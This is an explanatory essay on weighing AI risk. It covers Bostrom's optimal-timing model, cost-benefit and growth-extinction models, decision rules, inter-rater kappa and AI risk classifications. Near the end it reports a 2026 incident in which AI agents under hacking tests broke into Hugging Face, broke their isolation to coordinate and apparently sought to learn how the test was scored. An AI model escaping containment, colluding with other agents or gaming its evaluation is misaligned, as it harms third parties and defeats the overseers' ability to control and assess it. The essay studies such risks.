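On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Bostrom argues that people who hold this view should accept a surprisingly high risk from AI, even if they give extinction the same weight as any other way of killing eight billion people, because the people alive today are going to die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence, one that does what people want, might cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it.

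Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 1 in 1,400 a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now increases average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit is 33%.

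This calculation compares launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the system safer, so Bostrom adds the cost of waiting. Someone with a life expectancy of 40 years has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delays are as follows:

| Risk if launched now | Best delay if all years of life count equally | Best delay if later years count for less, at 3% a year |
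|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

The delay is so short when the risk of catastrophe is 20% because the gain and loss from waiting a year almost cancel out. Waiting reduces the risk by about 2 percentage points, but a person has a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that would have had an 80% chance of success, and so loses about a 2% chance of a very long life. When the risk is 50%, a year of waiting reduces it by about 5 points and the loss is only about 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

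Bostrom's formula also gives the risk at which people should stop waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death now, m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With the numbers above, this is about 19%. If success would raise life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, it is about 6%. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence could abolish ageing, which nobody knows.

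The best time to launch also depends on whose life we consider. By the same formula, someone who expects to live five more years should want a launch once the risk falls to 65%, but someone who expects seventy more should wait until it falls to 11%. Bostrom recognizes this conflict between people, which lies entirely within the cell for individual survival. He adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving them extra weight favours an earlier launch. That assumes they would receive the benefits, and his analysis does not cover the wider question of how countries and companies would share them.

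Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, and allowing for this attitude in Bostrom's model makes the best delays somewhat longer. They would be much longer if doctors were about to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom also expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the finished system, so he favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing for months or a few years before using the system widely. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

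### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He suspects that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. People may also care about future generations, their culture or the continuation of humanity, none of which appears in a count of their own years of life. Häggström adds that a company or government should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before it takes such a risk.

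In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. If they had done so, humanity might have died out long ago. An earlier generation with no realistic route to immortality would have faced worse odds than Bostrom assumes, but the objection still shows that his calculation omits a problem: each generation could rationally risk all later ones for its own benefit, and the people who lost most would have no say.

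Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He is working out what follows from one view that might form part of a more complex position, as he did for the opposite view in earlier papers. He also points out that governments spend much more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His critic answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

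Even on a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, average life expectancy cannot be the only thing that matters. Bostrom notes that the chance of extinction in his model could also represent the share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then score about the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept a plan to kill almost eight billion others so that a small minority could live for centuries.

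These objections do not refute the claim that delay does some harm. Supporters of a long pause should be able to say why the reduction in risk is worth the deaths that earlier cures would have prevented, and opponents should say how large a risk they are imposing on people who have not agreed to it.

### Buying safety with money

Concern for people alive today can also support more caution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter.

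Ord estimates that the next century carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply about a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is steady. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

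Shulman and Thornley estimate that a ten-year programme to reduce these risks would cost less than $400 billion. It would include better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, measures against accidental nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They assume that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points and calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

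1. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9.
2. Reducing the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves, on average, at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans.
3. US agencies put a value on preventing a death by studying what people pay to avoid small risks. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
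4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The programme's benefits would therefore cover its cost even without counting future people or foreigners.

The least certain number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. The programme would break even for living Americans if the reduction were about 0.08 points, but not if it were 0.05. Their best estimate is 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. The calculation covers the whole programme, of which AI safety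 and governance might account for up to $10 billion, so it does not show that each part is worth its cost.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on the loss of future generations, which they think would justify too much. If that loss is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by the present generation is worth a tiny reduction in risk. A government might then cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce risk almost as much and have voters' support.

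Both arguments consider people now alive, and their call for prevention is compatible with Bostrom's warning against delay when safety research can reduce risk without delaying anything. In Bostrom's model, suppose that the initial risk is 50% and that more funding lets researchers remove half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth. The best delay falls from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 3%. People now alive benefit from both changes. The two arguments conflict only when the available safety measure is itself a delay, and any assessment of that delay has to include the treatments that people would miss.

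### Jones's model of growth and extinction

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for economic growth. In his simplest model, society uses advanced AI for T years, during which consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk δ. Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors keep their new standard of living permanently.

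The model needs a value for being alive. Jones counts death as zero and a year of life in the United States today as u₀ = 6. This is because Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In the first version, each percentage increase in consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. After T years of growth, wellbeing is therefore u₀ + gT. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−δT), so society should choose T to maximize

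e^(−δT)(u₀ + gT).

One more year of AI adds g to wellbeing if humanity survives. It also brings a risk δ of losing everything people have by then, which is worth u₀ + gT. Society should stop when the two are equal:

g = δ(u₀ + gT), so T = 1/δ − u₀/g.

If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, T = 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises to about 55 times its present level, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one third.

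This enormous gamble raises expected wellbeing only from 6 to 0.67 × 10, or 6.7. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the formula gives T = 50 − 60 = −10, which means society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both rates for illustration, and nobody knows the real one well enough to choose between a 40-year boom and an immediate halt.

The answer also changes if extra consumption matters less as people get richer. A second car usually adds less to someone's life than the first. Economists describe how quickly the benefit shrinks with a number called γ (gamma). The formula above uses γ = 1. With γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It is 6 now and can never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. For a 1% yearly risk, Jones finds:

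| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Years of AI | Consumption compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In a second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI, and the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI. Even if AI immediately made everyone infinitely rich, a society with γ = 2 should accept at most a 7% risk of extinction, and one with γ = 3 at most 2.6%.

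The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives, because people tire of extra possessions faster than they tire of staying alive. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% with γ = 2. Bostrom's case for haste therefore depends much more on medical progress than on wealth.

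Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite wealth and γ = 2, discounting the future less lowers it from 7% to 3% if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Longer lives with an unchanged birth rate mean that more people are alive at any time, and Jones adds up the wellbeing of all of them far into the future.

The 91% figure assumes a choice between adopting the AI now and never having its benefits, so it should not persuade anyone who cares about the future to accept that much risk. If a safer system could provide the same treatments fifty years later, people would keep most of the future gain and face less risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay adoption until further safety work no longer helps.

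He also points out that the model makes a 10% chance of extinction equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk. Someone who cares about sharing risk equally may accept more, as Keeney's result shows.

### Three decision rules and where they fail

These arguments assign values to outcomes, but choosing between options also requires a decision rule. One rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Another is to treat rights as limits, so that some ways of treating people are wrong even if they would produce a higher expected value. A third is to minimize the risk of extinction and consider other benefits only when options carry the same risk.

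Suppose that monitoring everyone's use of AI for ten years would reduce the chance of a virus killing everyone from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average, this would save 8.2 million of the people now alive, and it would lower each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. Shulman and Thornley use a value of $7 million per life in their calculation, so this reduction would be worth $7,000 per person, or $700 a year. Under an expected-value rule that counted only people now alive, monitoring would be worthwhile if the average American would accept less than $700 a year as compensation for the loss of privacy.

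The answer could change if the monitoring system might also help a regime stay in power permanently. Even if privacy had no value, a system that added a 1% chance of a worldwide dictatorship would be worthwhile only if that dictatorship were less than a tenth as harmful as extinction, a comparison that cannot be made using market prices.

Maximising expected value goes wrong most clearly when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous value. Häggström quotes Bostrom's claim from 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives. Taken literally, this would justify letting 99 million people die to achieve that reduction. Nobody can estimate such a small change reliably, so the decision would rest on a number that might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or have the wrong sign. If the rule counts only living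 people, it can instead favour a huge gamble with humanity's future.

If rights limit what may be done for the sake of total benefit, a company could not risk everyone's life without their permission, however large the promised benefits, and a government could not read private conversations just because doing so slightly increased that total. But a right never to face any risk without consent would forbid driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to it. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to banning superintelligence. He proposes requiring a solid majority instead, which avoids the ban but exposes the outvoted minority to a risk they refused and gives people not yet born no vote.

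A right can also be too strong in an emergency. If blanket monitoring were the only way to stop a virus from killing everyone, few people would insist on privacy. Most defenders of rights therefore allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough. To set that threshold, they need some of the same estimates of probability and harm that they hoped to avoid.

A rule that always puts humanity's survival first doesn't require agreement about what the future is for, and it reflects the fact that survivors may recover from many losses but nobody recovers from extinction. But the rule sets no limit on what may be sacrificed. It would require permanent monitoring of everyone to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, and it would favor a secure dictatorship over a free society that was very slightly less safe. People don't follow such a rule in their own lives, since they accept a small risk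 of death when they cross busy roads to see their friends.

| Rule | Monitor everyone's use of AI? | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected value | If the lives saved outweigh the loss of privacy and the risk of tyranny | Tiny or unreliable probabilities can justify huge sacrifices |
| Treat rights as limits | Only with consent, or in a grave emergency | Almost every action imposes some risk, and someone must define an emergency |
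| Give priority to survival | Yes, if it lowers the risk of extinction at all | No cost to freedom or present lives is too great |

Each rule fails in different cases, so a government could use them to check one another. It could start by comparing the expected value of its options, reporting deaths, extinction and the loss of freedom separately and ignoring differences too small to estimate. It could then ask whether a milder measure would achieve most of the benefit. For instance, screening orders for the synthetic DNA needed to make a virus would invade far less privacy than reading everyone's conversations.

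If nothing except monitoring would work, the case for it is much stronger when there is good evidence of a large danger and when the people being monitored can end the monitoring. A law could limit searches to requests about dangerous pathogens, require a court to review the searches, and expire after two years unless an elected parliament renewed it. These limits might let some dangerous requests through, so the estimate of lives saved would have to be lower.

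## Checking a classification and finding its errors

How an analyst classifies the effects of monitoring partly determines whether its benefits seem to outweigh its drawbacks. An analyst who overlooks the risk of dictatorship, for example, will underestimate the drawbacks. People rarely notice their own omissions, so a second person should classify the same risks separately.

### Comparing two people's answers

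Two people can check a classification in five steps:

1. Describe each risk in a sentence or two that says what could happen, so that both people are classifying the same thing.
2. Classify every risk separately and write down the reason for each choice.
3. Measure how often the two people agree and how much of that agreement could be due to chance.
4. Discuss each disagreement and decide whether someone misapplied a rule, the rule is unclear, or the two people hold different views about facts or values.
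5. Rewrite the unclear rules and repeat the exercise with new risks.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Suppose that Maya and Tom each sort 100 risks into the four cells, after setting aside any at the intermediate level. The numbers are invented:

| | Tom: individual survival | Tom: individual development | Tom: species survival | Tom: species development | Maya's total |
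|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maya: individual survival** | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| **Maya: individual development** | 4 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| **Maya: species survival** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Maya: species development** | 0 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 32 |
| **Tom's total** | 18 | 50 | 12 | 20 | 100 |

They chose the same cell for 14 + 34 + 8 + 18 = 74 risks. Some of these matches would occur even if each had chosen at random in the same proportions. Both would then pick individual survival for 0.20 × 0.18 = 3.6% of the risks. Doing the same for all four cells gives

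0.036 + 0.190 + 0.012 + 0.064 = 0.302,

so they would agree about 30% of the time by chance. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.74 − 0.302) / (1 − 0.302) = 0.63.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly called "substantial", although these boundaries are arbitrary.

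The table is more useful than the single number because it shows where the rules are failing. Twelve of the 26 disagreements are risks that Maya put under species development and Tom put under individual development. Suppose Tom's notes show that he treated every harm that has already begun as individual. The two could then add a rule that when a harm begins does not determine its level. If Tom changed those twelve answers, kappa would rise to 0.80, but this would show only that they had settled those cases. They would need to classify new risks to find out whether the rule works.

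In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had an AI model score research papers on AI ethics and AI safety for how closely each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They also scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their agreement with the model (kappa) was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The lower figures better indicate how well separate coders agree, because the higher ones come from rescoring the same papers after reading the model's reasons.

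Kappa can be low even when two people agree on almost everything, if one category is rare. Suppose that Maya and Tom each call five risks out of 100 species-level, but only one risk is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100, yet kappa is only 0.16. The low value correctly reflects how little they agree about which risks threaten humanity. A high kappa can mislead, because two people with the same training may make the same mistake.

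### How the MIT AI Risk Repository was made

Large classifications face the same problems. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that each proposed a classification of AI risks. They tried to fit these risks into an existing classification of risks from language models, and revised its categories until the relevant risks fitted. The result has seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse, divided into 24 subdomains. A separate classification covers causes, including whether a human or an AI system causes the harm and whether the harm is intentional.

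They sorted 1,506 risks, or 87%, by domain. The other 219 lacked the necessary detail or did not fit their definition of a risk. For instance, one source listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. An analyst using the grid should keep such entries on a separate list until someone can say what might go wrong.

A single reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team when necessary. Many risks belong to more than one domain, and the reviewer put each of these in the most relevant one. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

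Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) ran a partial test in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They had the language model GPT-4o sort the 967 risks in an earlier version of the repository, and it chose the same domain as the human coders 83% of the time. If all seven domains were equally common, chance agreement would be 14% and kappa would be about 0.80. Kappa would be lower if some domains were much more common than others. Many of the mismatches were not clear errors. For example, one entry was about AI-generated content that could spread false information, discrimination and private data, which fits three domains.

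The repository also has the same gaps as the documents it draws on. Only 3% of them discuss the welfare of AI systems, and 7% discuss risks from many AI systems interacting. Slattery and colleagues left out non-English documents, and the repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is.

A classification built only from real incidents would have a different gap, because the species row of the grid would be almost empty. Rao and colleagues compared the repository with a database of AI incidents, compiled mostly from news reports. They found that governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which researchers emphasize, accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. News reports describe harm that has already happened, so they can't include extinction and will often miss a gradual loss of control. The low share therefore does not mean that researchers worry about the wrong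 things.

### Fitting seven domains into four cells

The domains describe kinds of hazard and harm, while the grid depends on who bears the harm and what they lose. Every domain therefore splits when an analyst tries to place it on the grid:

| Domain | One person | Groups and societies | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | A biased model denies someone a loan (development); a chatbot encourages self-harm (survival) | Citizens live in a less equal society | No obvious example |
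| Privacy and security | A model leaks a medical secret (development) | Hackers disable a city's services | Attackers turn a very powerful model against everyone (survival or development) |
| Misinformation | A patient follows false medical advice (survival) | Voters no longer share basic facts | People everywhere lose the means to correct shared errors (development) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | A scammer empties a savings account (development) | Propaganda corrupts an election | Terrorists release an engineered virus (survival) |
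| Human-computer interaction | A user loses touch with friends (development) | Officials stop checking an AI system's decisions | People hand over control of their future (development) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | A worker loses a job (development) | A region loses its main industry | A few people gain permanent power over everyone (development) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | A driverless car hits a cyclist (survival) | A faulty system shuts down a power grid | A misaligned system takes over (survival or development) |

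Using the 24 subdomains reduces the problem but does not remove it, because some subdomains, such as loss of human agency, cover more than one level. Slattery and colleagues point out that even the word "privacy" can refer to a model leaking data or to freedom from government surveillance. A leak may harm only the person whose data it reveals, but surveillance can make it harder for a whole society to hold its government accountable.

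Other subdomains describe causes rather than harms. An analyst can't assign competition between developers to a cell without first specifying what it might lead to, such as the release of an unsafe medical system or the loss of control over a superintelligence. The subdomain for AI welfare doesn't fit in the grid because the grid covers only harm to humans.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the seven domains to sort harms reported by news outlets in six countries. Within the AI safety domain, left-leaning American outlets wrote about problems such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning ones focused on mass harm and extinction. Two newspapers could therefore give "AI safety" the same share of their coverage while warning about different levels of risk, and a comparison of totals would miss the difference.

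### What the Delphi study put on one scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the repository's 24 subdomains to ask 272 experts from 37 countries which risks were most serious. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once for a world without new safeguards and once for a world with practical, cost-effective ones.

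Without new safeguards, these five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With practical safeguards, only five remained above 10%, though all 24 were still above 5%. These percentages cannot be added, because one disaster could involve several of the risks. For example, a race between developers might produce the dangerous capabilities that someone then uses in a weapon.

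The study rated harm to individuals and harm to humanity on the same scale. For physical harm, the catastrophic level began at one million deaths. An event that killed everyone would kill about 8,200 times as many people but receive the same rating. The middle level covered 1 to 99 casualties, so it did not distinguish one death from dozens. The catastrophic level also included financial losses above $100 billion and the worldwide collapse of democracy. The researchers acknowledged that these may not be equally bad, and suggested that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

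The 21.5% figure is therefore the chance of catastrophic harm, not of extinction. The study cites forecasting tournaments with much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, and notes that one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths. Differences between the participants may also explain some of the gap.

Risks with different possible outcomes can also have the same average score. A risk certain to cause middle-level harm scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. To make the results usable on the grid, a future study could ask the experts to judge who would bear the harm, whether anyone would survive, and whether the survivors could recover.

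The ranking also depended on the question asked. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power. Overreliance on AI was eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have cared about things the severity scale missed, or that some risks outside their field came to mind more easily. An analyst should check for both before treating either ranking as correct.

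### Does attention to one level crowd out the other?

Errors can also come from the choice of which risks to list. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords similarly warned that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But species-level risks have been neglected too. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) examined 21 major sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that none discussed existential threats.

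In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

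In the first experiment, reading headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and in the third by a similar 0.25. Capability ratings for immediate harms such as bias and misinformation also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by an amount small enough to be due to chance in the third. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

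The only sign of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

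This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers indifferent to present harms. It is weaker evidence about governments and funders, because they have to divide limited money between the two dangers, whereas a reader can rate both as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

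Existential risk does not seem to have dominated news coverage of AI up to 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that outlets in 27 countries wrote most about risks to society, while existential risks ranked fifth of six categories. Still, nobody knows what journalists would have written about if they had not covered existential risk.

Among researchers, the more obvious problem is that AI ethics and AI safety rarely engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied 3,555 papers, about half from two leading conferences on AI ethics and half from research on AI safety. They classified 95.4% as disengaged, meaning they did not engage seriously with the other field or with the tensions between the two. Only 59 papers engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. Few papers rejected the other field's approach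 outright, though ethics papers did so about four times as often (1.48%) as safety papers (0.34%).

Disengagement is often harmless, since a paper about one software fault may have no reason to discuss the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, so their results cannot show whether one field grows at the other's expense. But the results do suggest that the checking procedure would improve if one of the two people came from AI ethics and the other from AI safety, since they would be less likely to overlook the same harms.

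### Asking people about themselves and about society

Surveys of public opinion can mix the levels unless they ask about each one separately. The Pew Research Center asked separate questions about personal and national effects in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among American adults, 24% expected AI to benefit them personally, 43% expected it to harm them, and 17% thought it would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Among AI experts, 76% expected to benefit personally and 56% expected a positive effect on the country.

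Both groups were more hopeful about themselves than about the country, but the two questions were worded differently. Ipsos asked a more closely matched pair of questions in 32 countries and found that 37% of people expected AI to improve their own job and 31% expected it to improve the job market. All these answers date from 2024, and people may have changed their minds since.

News can also affect the two kinds of answer differently. Tyler and Cook (1984) argued that news reports change people's view of the danger to society more readily than their view of the danger to themselves. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) believe this kind of gap between societal and personal danger is a problem for campaigns about extinction, because the message offers little that people can connect to their own lives. They find that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and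 mental health.

Neither the Pew nor the Ipsos questions covered humanity as a whole. A survey designed for the grid would include identically worded questions about the effect of AI on each respondent's own life, their country and humanity, with separate questions about survival and development.

### Four common errors

Four errors leave signs that an analyst can look for in a finished classification:

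| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Treating present harms as individual and future harms as species-level | All the current harms are in the top row and all the forecasts are in the bottom row |
| Confusing a large number of victims with humanity | A risk changes level when only the number of victims changes |
| Rating an incident without victims as harmless | Escapes and failed safeguards all score zero |
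| Forcing one cell on a harm that has several | Two people choose different cells, and both have good reasons |

Tom made the mistake about dates when he put harms that had already begun under individual development. The mistake is easy to make because public debate often pairs a risk's date with its level. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, compared "existential" risks with "immediate" ones, which suited the claim they were testing but would not work as a test of level. A driverless lorry that kills a pedestrian in 2040 will harm an individual, whereas a worldwide loss of human control might already have begun. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert said the top misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". An analyst can find this error by sorting the risks by both date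 and level. If the list has no present species-level risks or no future individual-level ones, it is probably incomplete.

The Delphi study's top level begins at one million deaths, which makes it easy to confuse harm to many people with harm to humanity. If criminals used cloned voices to steal the savings of 50 million pensioners, the losses would still be individual. A takeover, however, could be a species-level harm from the first day even if nobody died.

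The third error is most dangerous when an incident reveals a weakness that could later cause much greater harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that agents supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated and worked together. The break-in harmed a company, but it would score zero in a record that counted only deaths and injuries.

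An analyst should make two entries for such an incident, one for the harm it caused and one for how it changes the estimated chance of worse harm. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst had thought there was a 10% chance that a company's safeguards were too weak to contain its next models, and that a break-in was three times as likely if they were. The break-in would raise the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which is different from wanting to take over the world. But the break-in is still a reason to expect that more capable agents might get past their safeguards.

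The fourth error often starts with a form that allows only one answer. If thieves steal a powerful AI model, they might use it to defraud a shopkeeper, help a dictator hold on to power or design a virus that could kill everyone. Maya might classify the theft under individual development and Tom under species survival, and further discussion would not show that either was wrong. They should list each harm separately, with its own probability.

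If they need to keep the theft as one entry, they can answer yes or no for each of the four cells and calculate a separate kappa for each cell. Agreement might then be high for individual survival and low for species development, in which case they would know to rewrite the species development rule first.
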